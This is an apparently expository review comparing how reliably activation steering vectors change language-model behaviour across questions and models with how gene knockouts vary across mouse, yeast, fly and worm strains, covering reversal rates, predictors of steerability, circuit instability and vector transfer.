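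All seven kinds of prompt produced vectors that worked on average, and none was clearly better than the rest. About a third of all questions moved the wrong way, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Braun reports a range of 29% to 43% across prompt types in the thesis that expands on this work. Even in the six most steerable datasets, where average gains were 2.1 to 3.2 logits, between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way. These figures come from a single coefficient of 1, so they can include cases of overshooting, unlike the slopes of Tan and colleagues.

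The seven vectors for a behavior often pointed in different directions. Their cosine similarity ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. But a dataset that was easy to steer with one vector was usually easy to steer with the others. Braun and colleagues conclude that reliability depends mostly on the behavior and little on the prompt.

The results for individual questions complicate that conclusion. Braun found that the correlation between prompt types was much more mixed for individual questions, and that vectors built from the five worked examples alone were negatively correlated with many of the others. One vector may therefore steer the wrong way on a question where another vector for the same behavior steers the right way. At least part of the problem must lie in what each vector contains, because questions that couldn't be steered toward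 a behavior should fail with every vector.

### Predicting which behaviors respond

How well the training examples agree may predict whether a steering vector will be reliable. CAA computes a vector by averaging activation differences, one per question. Braun and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each difference and the resulting vector. Datasets with higher similarity had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

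Braun's thesis also reports the ratio of the differences' average length to the length of their mean. This ratio would be 1 if all the differences pointed the same way. It was about 2 for the most steerable datasets and more than 4 for the least steerable. Its inverse is the average cosine similarity between the differences and their mean, weighted by length. That similarity is around 0.5 for the best datasets and below 0.25 for the worst, so even for a behavior that steers well, a typical training difference is about 60 degrees from the steering vector.

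The other predictor is how well the positive and negative activations separate when projected onto the steering direction. The measure is

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}},$$

the distance between the two means divided by the typical spread around them. It too correlated with larger effects and fewer reversals.

Braun acknowledges that neither correlation proves a cause, and one result in the thesis gives a reason to doubt that agreement causes reliability. Adding instructions to the training prompts made the differences much more similar to each other. With an instruction and no filled-in answer, vectors built from small subsets of the questions were already almost the same as those built from all of them. But adding instructions didn't make the vectors more reliable. This is probably because every positive example then contains much the same instruction,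 so the differences all reflect the instruction, whether or not they also represent the behavior in a similar way. Agreement can help rank behaviors when the training prompts are all of one kind, but raising it by rewriting the prompts doesn't seem to improve reliability.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, appear to contradict the result on separation. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, pirates, unusual punctuation and Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 score the output for the trait from 0 to 100. The separation between positive and negative examples was essentially uncorrelated with the average score ($r = -0.045$). With only 50 behaviors, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.3 and +0.25, so any link is probably weak.

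The two studies measured separation and outcome differently. Bas and Novak measured separation as the difference between the means, without dividing by the spread. Means that are 4 apart with a spread of 4 give a $d'$ of 1, while means that are 2 apart with a spread of 0.5 give a $d'$ of 4, so the two measures can rank behaviors in opposite orders. Bas and Novak also correlated separation with the trait score of the steered text, not with the change from unsteered text, so a trait that the model shows anyway would score high even if the vector had no effect.

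That doesn't completely remove the disagreement. In Braun's data, the more steerable behaviors also had longer steering vectors, and a vector's length is the raw distance between the means. Some of this correlation probably arises because the coefficient was fixed at 1, which makes a longer vector a stronger intervention. Settling how much of the conflict is real would require computing both measures on the same behaviors, with free text and a subtracted baseline.

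A third predictor is the share of prompts for which the logit lens ranks the correct word first. The logit lens applies the model's final output matrix to the state at an earlier layer to see which word the model would predict from there. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested this predictor in five models on 24 concepts, each with two classes of answer. In each model, the highest share in any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across the concepts. For continents, the share peaked at about 0.70, and steering in Llama 8B raised the probability of the target word by 0.77. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, the share stayed below 0.05, and steering typically raised the probability by less than 0.01.

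| | Predictor | Outcome | Test | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | Agreement of training differences; $d'$ | Change in logit difference; share of reversals | 36 multiple-choice datasets, one model | Significant for both |
| Bas and Novak | Raw distance between means | Average trait score of steered text | 50 behaviors in free text, one model | None found |
| Billa | Logit-lens accuracy | Change in probability of one word | 24 two-class concepts, five models | 0.86 to 0.91 |

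Billa's correlations are impressive, but the method nearly guarantees part of them. Late in a network, a vector that the output matrix already maps to "Paris" will raise the probability of "Paris". It is less obvious how to apply the method to sycophancy or honesty, which have no single word to look for. All three predictors also describe whole behaviors, so none of them identifies the questions on which a vector will backfire.

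### The effect of one component on one input

Researchers who remove or replace parts of a model face the same variation. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined the effect of a single connection between components. They define the effect of connection $e$ on input $x$ as

$$S(e, x, x') = Y(x, M_e(x')) - Y(x, M_e(x)),$$

where $M_e(x)$ is the value that the connection carries on $x$, $M_e(x')$ is the value it carries on an altered input $x'$, and $Y$ is the outcome. For one pair of inputs, this is an exact number. Over a whole task it is a random variable, because it changes with every pair one draws, and what researchers usually report is an estimate of its mean.

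They computed the exact effects in GPT-2 small on two narrow tasks, choosing the correct one of two names and completing a date range with a later year. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often close to half the mean. If the effects followed a bell curve, about 2% of inputs would have an effect in the opposite direction from the mean. By the same rough calculation, if steering has the reverse effect on a third of the questions in a dataset, the standard deviation is about 2.3 times the mean. The comparison is loose because steering datasets are far more varied than sentences produced from a template, but it suggests that steering effects on real questions are several times more variable than the effects of single connections on a narrow task.

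Exact effects take a lot of compute to calculate, so most researchers approximate them with gradients. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, the approximate scores varied more across inputs, relative to their mean, than the exact effects did, and their standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

This matters for circuit discovery, in which researchers average the scores over a dataset and keep the most important connections as the "circuit" for a task. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of each dataset and found a circuit from each. The average overlap between two such circuits, measured as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either, was 0.56. Two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. Paraphrased prompts gave a higher overlap of 0.80. The method mattered even more than the data. In one task, changing how the scores were averaged and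 what replaced the original values left an overlap of only 0.09.

This instability comes from the approximate scores, which are noisier, and from the cutoff, which turns a small change in a borderline score into the presence or absence of a connection. Averaging alone doesn't cause it, since 100 inputs are enough to estimate the mean to within about 5% when the standard deviation is half the mean. A developer who uses a threshold to label a steering vector "reliable" or "unreliable" would face the same instability.

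### Cues, directions and interactions

Three explanations for reversed steering effects are still possible. A vector may carry a cue that happened to accompany the behavior in the training data. A behavior may have no single direction, so no one vector suits every question. Or the vector may be right, but the rest of the network may respond to it differently on different inputs. I expect most real cases to be mixtures of these, but each explanation calls for a different remedy. Better training data, for example, would help in the first case but not the third.

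The evidence for cues is the most direct. Besides the letters and the Yes/No wording, it includes an experiment in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026). The experiment used function vectors, which average the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. It kept the task the same but changed which label stood for which answer. The unsteered models followed the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse to match, and part of it still favored the old label. Someone who scored this test by meaning would record reversed effects, although the vector was still favoring the same word.

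What a vector captures also depends on where its activations come from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) kept the steering method fixed and changed only the text and token positions used to build the vector. They tested the vectors on free-text generation in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Vectors built from the last token of an instruction and question, just before the answer, succeeded 48% of the time on average. The rate was 25% for vectors built from the last token of a prompt with its answer, the option closest to CAA, and 20% for vectors averaged over the answer alone. Ye and colleagues infer that steering works best with activations from just before the model produces a behavior, because later activations mostly reflect that the behavior is already in the text.

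This seems to conflict with the finding that seven kinds of training prompt did about equally well, but the tests were different. Braun and colleagues used one layer, one coefficient and multiple-choice questions, whereas Ye and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength for each source and required readable text that showed the behavior.

Braun favors the explanation that some behaviors have no single direction. That would produce low agreement between training differences, but so would badly written questions or a mixture of cues. The thesis also reports that a trained linear classifier could separate the positive and negative activations even for behaviors that steer badly. We can't safely infer from this that a better direction exists and that averaging misses it, because each classifier had 1,000 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where a flat boundary can separate almost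 any two groups of points.

A better test would be to search one part of a dataset for the vector that has the reverse effect on the fewest questions, then try it on the rest. If it worked there, the behavior had a usable direction all along. If no single vector worked, but two or three vectors each worked on a recognizable group of questions, then what the dataset treats as one behavior would be several.

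Letter cues are easier to isolate. Tan and colleagues compared questions whose matching answer was A with others whose matching answer was B. Asking every question twice, with the letters swapped the second time, would separate the effect on the behavior from the effect on the letter. In the earlier example, where the effects were +1.5 and −0.5, the effect on the behavior is half their sum, 0.5, and the effect on the letter is half their difference, 1. If the effect on the behavior still changed sign from question to question, the letter could not be the reason.

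To show an interaction, an experimenter would keep the question and the vector fixed, change one element of the context, and apply the epistasis formula to the four outcomes. Normalization and thresholds make some interaction almost certain, but the number of reversals it explains is unknown.

An effect that changes with the input isn't always a fault. Shih and colleagues also trained 7-billion-parameter models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. They then edited the activations at one written state to encode a different state, leaving the visible text unchanged. In the two versions of the task, the model's next step followed from the edited state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. Changing the upcoming move changed the result of the edit, as it should, because the right answer depends on both the state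 and the move. By the same reasoning, a vector that truly made a model more cautious would make it say yes to some questions and no to others.

### Free text and larger models

The counts of reversed questions come mainly from multiple-choice tests on Llama 2 7B Chat, from 2023, and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Tan and colleagues extended part of their analysis to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and found that largely the same datasets were steerable across models, but they compared only averages. They used multiple-choice questions because free text is hard to score objectively, and they cite earlier work in which the two kinds of test generally gave similar results. That work also compared average effects on each behavior, so it doesn't show whether steering would shift a third of replies in the wrong direction in ordinary conversation.

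More recent studies have scored free text or compared more methods. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) introduces *SteerScope*, a test suite that covers 23 methods at two model scales and includes measures of generalization and of sensitivity to the training sample. Ye and colleagues scored free text, as did Bas and Novak, who found large differences between kinds of behavior. On personality traits, steering did slightly better than prompting the same model (90.8 against 87.9), but on public figures it did far worse (51.4 against 89.1), perhaps because a vector can change a model's manner more easily than it can supply facts about someone's life.

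Average scores and success rates like these can't reveal a reversal, because they don't compare each steered reply with an unsteered reply to the same prompt. A single pair of replies wouldn't be enough, since the honesty of a model's answers can vary by chance when it samples its words. Counting reversals in free text would take several replies to every prompt, both with and without the vector, and a judge consistent enough to detect a small difference between the two sets.

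## The same gene knockout in different strains

Counting reversals requires repeated measurements with and without the intervention, which geneticists have made across strains of mice. In a 2016 paper in *Neuron*, Laura Sittig, Abraham Palmer and colleagues tested two genes, already known to have effects in single strains, in crosses with 30 strains.

The genes were *Cacna1c* and *Tcf7l2*. Human variants of both are associated with psychiatric disorders, though *Tcf7l2* is better known for its link to type 2 diabetes. Sittig and Palmer (2017) describe the design in *Palmer4*, the public record of the *Cacna1c* data. They mated normal females from each of the 30 strains with males from C57BL/6J, the most widely used laboratory strain. The males carried one null allele, a version of the gene that makes no working product. Every pup inherited one set of chromosomes from C57BL/6J and the other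 from its mother's strain. Because both parents were inbred, pups of the same sex from one cross were genetically almost identical, except that about half had the null allele. Each cross therefore had its own controls, and any difference between crosses in the allele's effect is epistasis between allele and strain.

This is a fairly mild test of context. The carriers kept one working copy of the gene, so they were not complete knockouts. All the crosses also shared half their genome, and a variant from the mother's strain that acts only in two copies could not have an effect.

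The researchers weighed the mice and used standard tests to measure their anxiety in a box with a light and a dark half, their movement in an open arena, how long they stayed still in water, and how much a loud noise startled them. BioWorld's *Single mouse strain research strains credibility, study shows* reports that the effects depended very strongly on the strain. Losing one copy of a gene often had a much larger effect in some strains than in others, and in four instances it had opposite effects in different strains. For example, losing one copy of *Tcf7l2* made some strains startle less and others startle more.

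*Genetic Variants Associated With Resilience in Human and Animal Studies* contrasts three animal studies that linked *Cacna1c* to resilience under stress with Sittig's finding that most effects of the null allele did not generalize. Palmer told BioWorld that strain also mattered much more than sex, which the US National Institutes of Health already requires researchers to consider. All the mice came from one vendor and lived together, so gut bacteria are unlikely to explain the differences between strains.

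A reversal between two strains picked from the extremes is weak evidence that an allele's effect depends on the strain. Even if the allele did nothing, one or two of 30 strains would show a "significant" effect on any given trait at the usual 5% threshold, and chance would decide the direction. The strong interaction across the whole panel is better evidence because it doesn't depend on which pair one picks.

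A later experiment found a more consistent average effect. Tabbaa, Knoll and Levitt (2023), in *Mouse population genetics phenocopies heterogeneity of human Chd8 haploinsufficiency*, studied a gene whose mutations often cause autism in people. They mated females that lacked one copy of *Chd8* with males from 33 strains and tested eight carriers and eight controls of each sex per cross, more than 1,000 mice in all. The Transmitter's *CHD8 mutation in 33 mouse strains yields range of traits* reports that when all the strains were pooled, carriers differed from controls on almost every measure. For instance, carriers had larger brains and more often won a confrontation in a narrow tube. But the effects varied by strain. In three crosses, both sexes showed significant changes in seven traits, while two other crosses showed changes in only two or three.

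Counts of significant traits exaggerate such differences. With eight mice in each group, an effect of one standard deviation reaches significance a little less than half the time, so two strains with identical effects could easily have different counts. The strain's baseline also matters. Levitt told The Transmitter that the usual laboratory strain is among the least social, which leaves little room for a mutation to make it less social. Similarly, a steering vector can't raise a probability much when it is already close to 1.

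### Screens of many genes

Experiments on one or two genes can't show how common background effects are, particularly when researchers choose genes already linked to disease. Goldstein and Ehrenreich review seven screens that disrupted many genes in two or more genetic backgrounds. Four used baker's yeast, which can live with a single copy of each gene, so one deletion removes the gene completely.

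Dowell and colleagues ran the first large screen in 2010, deleting the same 5,100 genes in two yeast strains and recording only whether the yeast survived. *The impact of the genetic background on gene deletion phenotypes* (Galardini, Busby and colleagues, 2019) measured growth instead. A robot placed colonies from four strains on plates under 38 conditions, including heat, drugs and a lack of amino acids, and the researchers used colony size as a measure of fitness.

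They assumed that the effects of a deletion and a condition on growth multiply, and counted a phenotype only when growth differed significantly from this prediction, as either resistance or sensitivity to the condition. Each phenotype is therefore already an interaction between a deletion and a condition, and a difference between strains is a third-order interaction of the kind that C introduced in the earlier table. If a deletion slowed one strain by the same proportion in every condition and left another strain unharmed, they would not have counted this as a difference.

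The other two yeast screens used the offspring of a cross between two strains, so each offspring had its own mixture of the parents' genes. Mullis, Matsui and colleagues (2018), in *The complex underpinnings of genetic background effects*, deleted 47 genes that help to package DNA or control its use, and looked for deletions that made the offspring's growth vary more. This method misses background effects that leave the variation unchanged, such as when a deletion takes one offspring's growth from 1 to 2 and another's from 2 to 1. Johnson and colleagues introduced 710 known null mutations into such offspring and compared each mutant's growth with that of its unmutated progenitor.

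Chari and Dworkin (2013), in *The conditional nature of genetic interactions*, removed segments of chromosome from fruit flies that already had a wing mutation and recorded which losses changed the wing in each of two strains. The two worm studies used RNA interference (RNAi), which reduces a gene's activity by destroying the RNA copies that cells use to make its protein. Vu and colleagues tested 1,353 genes in two strains, and Paaby and colleagues tested 29 genes in 55 strains.

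| Screen | Genes or segments disrupted | Backgrounds | Outcome | Depended on background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dowell and colleagues | 5,100 in yeast | 2 strains | Survival | 57 genes |
| Galardini and colleagues | 3,786 in yeast | 4 strains | Growth in 38 conditions | 18.5% of phenotypes, average per pair of strains |
| Mullis and colleagues | 47 in yeast | Offspring of one cross | Spread of growth rates | 7 (15%) |
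| Johnson and colleagues | 710 in yeast | Offspring of one cross | Growth | Up to 32% |
| Chari and Dworkin | 723 segments in flies | 2 strains | Wing form | 146 (20%) |
| Vu and colleagues | 1,353 in worms | 2 strains | Development, reproduction | 247 (18%) |
| Paaby and colleagues | 29 in worms | 55 strains | Embryonic development | 29 (100%) |

Paaby and colleagues' figure of 100% is not comparable with the others, because they selected genes known to matter for the embryo and had 55 strains in which to find a difference.

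### Why the estimates range from 15% to 89%

Leaving out Paaby's study, Goldstein and Ehrenreich put the share of tested mutations with background effects at 15% to 32%. That range includes the many mutations that had no measurable effect in any strain. They also give a range of 74% to 89%, which counts only mutations with a measurable effect.

In Chari and Dworkin's fly screen, the 146 background-dependent segments were 20% of the 723 tested, but about 74% of those that changed the wing in at least one strain. This implies that only about 200 segments had any effect. The other 500 or so count as consistent across strains only because they had no effect in either.

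The higher figure is more relevant to someone who has seen an effect in one strain and wants to know whether to expect it in another, but it is also easier to inflate. If a mutation has exactly the same effect in two strains, and an experiment has a 50% chance of detecting it in each, the experiment will detect it in both strains a quarter of the time and in just one strain half of the time. Two-thirds of such mutations that it detects would therefore appear to be strain-specific, although none of them is. A screen has to test the difference between strains directly instead of comparing two lists of significant results.

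Galardini and colleagues tested for differences between strains and estimated how often the test gave a false alarm. Their plates held duplicate colonies of 2,326 deletions. When they treated the duplicates as if they came from different strains, between 0% and 4.5% of phenotypes appeared to differ, depending on the strain. The 18.5% that differed between real pairs of strains is well above this false alarm rate.

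Agreement across all four strains was much lower in the same data. Only 9% to 24% of a strain's deletion phenotypes were significantly present in all four. Part of the difference comes from counting only phenotypes that carry over to all three other strains. If a phenotype had an independent 80% chance of carrying over to each one, it would carry over to all three only 51% of the time. A phenotype also has to be strong enough to detect in every strain, which lowers the number further.

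The figures for pairs of strains fall in between. The average share of phenotypes that two strains had in common ranged from 58% to 84%, after Galardini and colleagues excluded ambiguous cases. These shares imply more change than 18.5%, presumably because the 18.5% is a fraction of all phenotypes, including ambiguous ones. "About a fifth of effects differ" and "less than a quarter of effects are universal" are therefore both fair descriptions of the same experiment.

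Many knockouts show no obvious phenotype in the laboratory, but *Beyond Mendel* notes that researchers usually discover more functions as they test more realistic conditions. Some mutations that now count as harmless in every strain may therefore turn out to have effects, which may or may not vary between strains. For this reason, and because most of the screens used few strains, Goldstein and Ehrenreich think 15% to 32% is more likely to be too low than too high.

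All seven screens removed genes or strongly reduced their activity, so they give little information about weaker changes. For those, Goldstein and Ehrenreich could cite only a narrow example, a study of 5,184 versions of a single yeast gene. In that study, the effect of changing one DNA letter often depended on the other letters.

### Lethal effects and graded effects

A knockout's effect on survival is more consistent across strains than its effect on growth or behavior. Dowell and colleagues found 894 genes essential in both yeast strains and 57 essential in only one, so 94% of the genes essential in either strain were essential in both. No screen of a graded trait found agreement that high among mutations with a measurable effect.

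This probably has two causes. First, some genes do a job that nothing else in the cell can do, and small differences in the rest of the genome can't make up for the loss. Second, survival is a coarse measure. If a strain dies whenever its fitness falls below 1, and a deletion lowers fitness from 10 to 0.5 in one strain and to 0.1 in another, both strains die and the screen shows no difference between them. The two strains in Dowell's screen were also closely related.

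But the growth data suggest a similar core of stable effects. The phenotypes that Galardini and colleagues found in all four strains included those of genes central to the relevant response. For example, yeast without *HOG1* were sensitive to osmotic stress in every strain, and yeast without *PDR5*, whose protein pumps drugs out of the cell, were sensitive to drugs. Genes whose phenotypes changed between strains tended to have more known interactions with other genes and proteins. The difference was moderate, about half a standard deviation, and remained when the researchers compared genes with similar numbers of phenotypes.

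In yeast, only 3% to 5% of the phenotypes that differed between two strains changed sign, so that a deletion made one strain resistant to a condition and the other sensitive to it. These reversals were on the order of 1% of all deletion phenotypes. In the clearest case, deleting *MET5* badly harmed two strains that lacked amino acids but made the laboratory strain S288C more resistant. The S288C library also lacks a related gene, *MET17*, and Galardini and colleagues suggest that the two losses may interact.

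Reversals may be more common in behavior than in growth. More growth is generally better, and deleting a working gene seldom increases it. Startle and anxiety have no clearly better level, and several opposing processes can raise or lower them. The four reversals in Sittig's mice don't establish this difference, because nobody has counted reversals in the same way for both behavior and growth.

### How crosses locate the responsible genes

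Once a mutation has different effects in two strains, geneticists can search for the variants responsible. They call these variants modifiers. The search takes advantage of the shuffling of genes in a cross:

1. Cross a strain that the deletion harms with one that it leaves unharmed. Each offspring inherits a different mixture of the two genomes.
2. Introduce the deletion into the offspring, and measure each one with and without it.
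3. At each location in the genome, sort the offspring by which parent's version they inherited, and compare the average effect of the deletion in the two groups.
4. Where the averages clearly differ, a modifier lies at or near that location.

One location in the genome is often not enough to explain why a deletion affects strains differently. Suppose the deletion reduces growth by 4 units, but only in the quarter of offspring that inherited the sensitive parent's version at both of two locations. Sorting the offspring by either location alone gives an average loss of 2 in one group and 0 in the other, so each location looks like a modifier with its own effect. The best additive model built from those averages predicts a loss of 3 for offspring with both sensitive versions, 1 for those with only one, and −1 for those with neither. The true losses are 4, 0 and 0, so the model wrongly predicts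 that the deletion will help offspring with neither sensitive version.

Mullis and colleagues carried out such a search for the seven deletions that stood out in their screen. They read the genomes of 1,411 offspring, 164 of them without any of the deletions, and measured growth in ten environments. They tested whether a genomic location's influence on growth differed between the mutant and normal populations, rather than measuring each offspring both with and without a deletion. Because epistasis is symmetric, this comparison measures the same interaction.

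The study found 1,086 genetic effects that changed when one of the seven genes was missing, and only 125 that did not. Six of the deletions each interacted with 73 to 118 effects, while the seventh, the deletion of *HOS3*, interacted with 543. In 89% of cases, the deletion interacted with a combination of two or three locations in the genome.

When two locations were involved, their joint interaction accounted for an average of 78% of the variation in the response to the deletion, compared with a third in the example above. A share this high means that the influence of one location largely disappears or reverses depending on the other. The high average is probably partly a selection effect, since pairs with strong joint interactions are more likely to be included in the list. Mullis and colleagues also chose these seven deletions because they increased the spread in growth, so the counts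 describe mutations whose effects depend strongly on genetic background, not typical mutations.

The modifiers also depended on the environment. Even with a more lenient threshold, only 29% of the 1,086 effects were detectable in any environment besides the one where they were first found, so a list of modifiers from one environment would be a poor guide to how the same deletion behaves in another. Each location usually contains several genes, so finding the variant responsible takes further crosses or editing the DNA directly.

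### Differences that do not come from the strain

Two strains can appear to respond differently to an intervention because its effect on the target gene was stronger in one than in the other. RNAi, for instance, works better in some worm strains than in others. If it removes 90% of a gene's product in one strain and 40% in another, the outcomes will differ even if both strains would respond identically to the same loss. Goldstein and Ehrenreich consider the worm estimates sound because both research groups corrected for differences in how well RNAi worked.

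Deletion libraries also contain errors. Galardini and colleagues remade 16 of their deletions in all four strains and compared them with the library versions. Fewer than 3% of phenotypes differed between the two versions in three of the strains, but nearly 18% did in S288C, which has the oldest library. The cells in that library had most likely picked up further mutations, some of which may have compensated for the missing gene. S288C also had the least in common with the other strains, at 58%, so part of its apparent difference must come from errors in its library, which would have looked like a real background effect without the new deletions.

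In mice, the DNA next to the deleted gene can cause a similar problem. Researchers made many older knockouts in cells from a strain called 129 and then bred the mutation into C57BL/6 over several generations. Each generation replaces more of the 129 genome, but breeders keep only animals with the mutation, so the stretch of 129 DNA around it shrinks slowly. After ten generations it still makes up roughly 1% of the genome. Variants in that stretch, called passenger variants, are present in every knockout and absent from every control, so in an ordinary comparison their effects look like effects of the deleted gene.

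Mice with the same strain name can also differ genetically, so two laboratories that both report using "C57BL/6" may have tested different backgrounds. The review *Rodent strain differences in sensory function and gating* describes genetic differences that have accumulated between C57BL/6J and C57BL/6N, two lines with a common origin. Comparisons among C57BL/6 lines have found differences in motor coordination, pain sensitivity and conditioned fear.

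Finally, there is more than one way to disable a gene. Four laboratories removed the protein made by *H3f3b*, one of two mouse genes that code for the same histone, a protein around which cells wrap their DNA. Two got healthy mice, and the other two got mice that often or always died young. Geneticists have usually explained the conflict by strain and by how well the other gene, *H3f3a*, compensates. *A tale of a different tail* (Zhang, Chung and Wen, 2026) adds a third possible explanation, the long stretch at the end of *H3f3b*'s RNA that doesn't code for protein but can affect how cells process and regulate the RNA.

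| Version of *H3f3b* | Makes the protein | End stretch | Mice with two copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knoepfler laboratory | No | Deleted | Reduced survival, poor fertility |
| Mann laboratory | No | Kept, but after an added signal that ends the RNA early | Die around birth |
| Magnuson laboratory | No | Kept in place | Outwardly normal |
| Wen laboratory | No | Kept, directly after a fluorescent marker | Viable and fertile |
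| Tagged version | Yes | Kept, but farther from the coding part | Most die within about a week |

The last two rows are the most informative because both versions came from the same mixed colony. Mice with no protein from this gene lived, while most mice with the protein and a displaced end stretch died, so losing the protein can't explain the deaths. Zhang and colleagues also crossed the two lines. Ten of the 28 offspring carried one copy of each altered version, against an expected seven, and all were healthy. This fits the idea that a correctly placed end stretch on one copy can make up for a displaced one on the other, but doesn't prove it, because the versions also differ in other ways. Zhang and colleagues offer the idea as a partial explanation and propose testing it with matched versions of the gene. The same issue arises with ablation in neural networks, which can mean setting a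 component to zero or to its average.

### Human carriers who stay healthy

Similarly, some people who carry a disease mutation never develop the disease. Penetrance is the share of carriers who show any sign of a condition, and expressivity is how strongly they show it. Galardini and colleagues note that incomplete penetrance is common even in disorders caused by a single gene, and that researchers have identified modifiers for many human diseases. Mullis and colleagues list colorectal cancer, hypertension and phenylketonuria among the conditions influenced by genetic background. People with *CHD8* mutations often have autism, intellectual disability, digestive problems and unusually large heads, but not every carrier has all of these.

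Such differences are harder to attribute to genetic background in people than in mice, because human carriers also differ in diet, medical care and upbringing. Even mice of a fully inbred strain differ from one another, and *Beyond Mendel* attributes this to a mixture of outside influences, random variation in development and measurement error. A carrier may therefore be healthy because of a protective variant or just by chance.

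Estimates of penetrance also depend on how doctors find the carriers. Suppose 300 of 1,000 carriers fall ill. If a clinic tests those 300 and finds another 30 carriers among their healthy relatives, it will estimate penetrance at 91%, though the true figure is 30%. Testing people regardless of their health removes this bias and usually finds more healthy carriers.

Wild yeast strains sometimes carry mutations that appear to disable a gene, and geneticists know what deleting most of those genes does in the laboratory strain. Yet earlier studies cited by Galardini and colleagues found that such mutations only weakly predict how the wild strains grow. Their own search for natural variants that affect growth, in 925 yeast isolates, gave a similar result. The genes it identified for a given condition were no more likely than others to have a deletion phenotype in that condition. Natural variants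 are often milder than deletions, and a strain that lost a gene long ago has had time to adapt, so the comparison isn't a direct test of background effects. Still, it means that a catalog of knockout effects from one strain is of limited use for explaining the differences among others.

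## The same steering vector in different models

A strain corresponds to one set of weights, so the equivalent of putting one mutation into several yeast or mouse strains is to add one steering vector, unchanged, to several models and compare the effects. Much of the work on whether steering carries over between models uses a different vector in each model instead. Some researchers rerun the whole method in each model to get a new vector, which resembles making a new mutation in each strain and hoping for the same trait. Others translate a vector from one model's activation space into another's, which alters the vector and resembles looking for the counterpart of a mouse gene in another species.

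We can expect a steering vector from one model to work unchanged in another only if both models use roughly the same coordinates. A model and its fine-tuned versions usually share coordinates because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights. Two models that started from different random weights may have residual streams of the same width, but nothing makes the 500th coordinate stand for the same thing in both.

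### Rebuilding the vector in each model

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three existing steering methods in up to 36 models from 14 families, ranging in size from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The original studies had covered only a handful of models.

One of the methods, DoLa, compares the word probabilities at the final layer with those the model would give at an earlier layer, and favors words whose probability has risen. It adds no vector. The original results covered only Llama 1. Da Silva and colleagues tried DoLa on ten models with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Even with the best settings, accuracy rose in only two models, stayed the same in five and fell in three. It rose from 0.26 to 0.32 in Llama 7B but fell from 0.44 to 0.39 in Qwen 2 72B. The other model that improved, Pythia, lost three points on a second test of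 factual accuracy. A scoring error had also inflated the original results, and correcting it cut the gain in Llama 7B on another TruthfulQA measure from 0.23 to 0.11.

The other two methods compress worked examples into a vector. A model prompted with five countries and their capitals will usually give the capital of a sixth, and the vector should produce the same answer without the examples. Function vectors come from selected attention heads. Task vectors replace the whole state at one layer with the state from a prompt that contains examples. Da Silva and colleagues tested both on 11 tasks, including antonyms, past tenses and translation. The table gives the percentage of model-task combinations in which the vector recovered a given share of the model's accuracy with five examples.

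| Method | 50% recovered | 75% recovered | 90% recovered | All recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic, because each one uses the best layer for that model and task. The large gain from tuning suggests many failures come from reusing settings that suited the original model. For example, ten attention heads are generally enough for a function vector in GPT-J, but in Mistral 7B v0.3 the vector for capitals had no effect until it included 128. Da Silva and colleagues found no architectural difference that predicted where the methods would fail, though task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven of the larger models they tried.

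Tan and colleagues found that steerability depends more on the dataset than on the model for CAA, which is not one of the three methods. When a method fails in a new model, the method may have produced a bad vector, or the model may respond differently to a good one. Moving a single vector between models removes that ambiguity.

### Moving a vector unchanged

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, moved vectors between models with a common origin. They started with a vector of zeros at every layer and used reinforcement learning to adjust the vectors until the model solved more math problems, while its weights stayed fixed. They did this separately for base models, for "instruct" versions trained to follow instructions, and for versions trained further on mathematics. Then they swapped the vectors and scored each swap as

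$$\frac{y_{\text{borrowed}} - y_{\text{none}}}{y_{\text{own}} - y_{\text{none}}},$$

where $y$ is the recipient's average accuracy on math tests with borrowed vectors, with no vectors or with its own. A score of 1 means that the borrowed vectors work as well as the recipient's own, and a negative score means that they do harm.

| Vectors moved | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
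| From base to instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| From instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| From base to math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| From math to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| From instruct to math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| From math to instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Thirteen of the 14 swaps helped, but the median score was only 0.34. In the exception, vectors from the 7-billion-parameter math model lowered the accuracy of the instruct model, although they gave the base model 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors. This is the closest parallel to an allele with opposite effects in two strains.

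In all three families, vectors transferred better from base to instruct (0.55 to 0.94) than from instruct to base (0.28 to 0.38). That is encouraging for anyone who builds a vector before fine-tuning, but the scoring may exaggerate the difference, because it divides the gain from a borrowed vector by the gain from the model's own vector. For example, if their own vectors add 30 points to the base model and 10 to the instruct model, which has less room to improve, then borrowed vectors that add 9 points to each would score 0.3 on the base model and 0.9 on the instruct model.

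Some of these vectors' effects are also fairly shallow. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt gave about three-quarters of the vector's gain. Such a vector would presumably do little for a related model that already begins its answers with "To".

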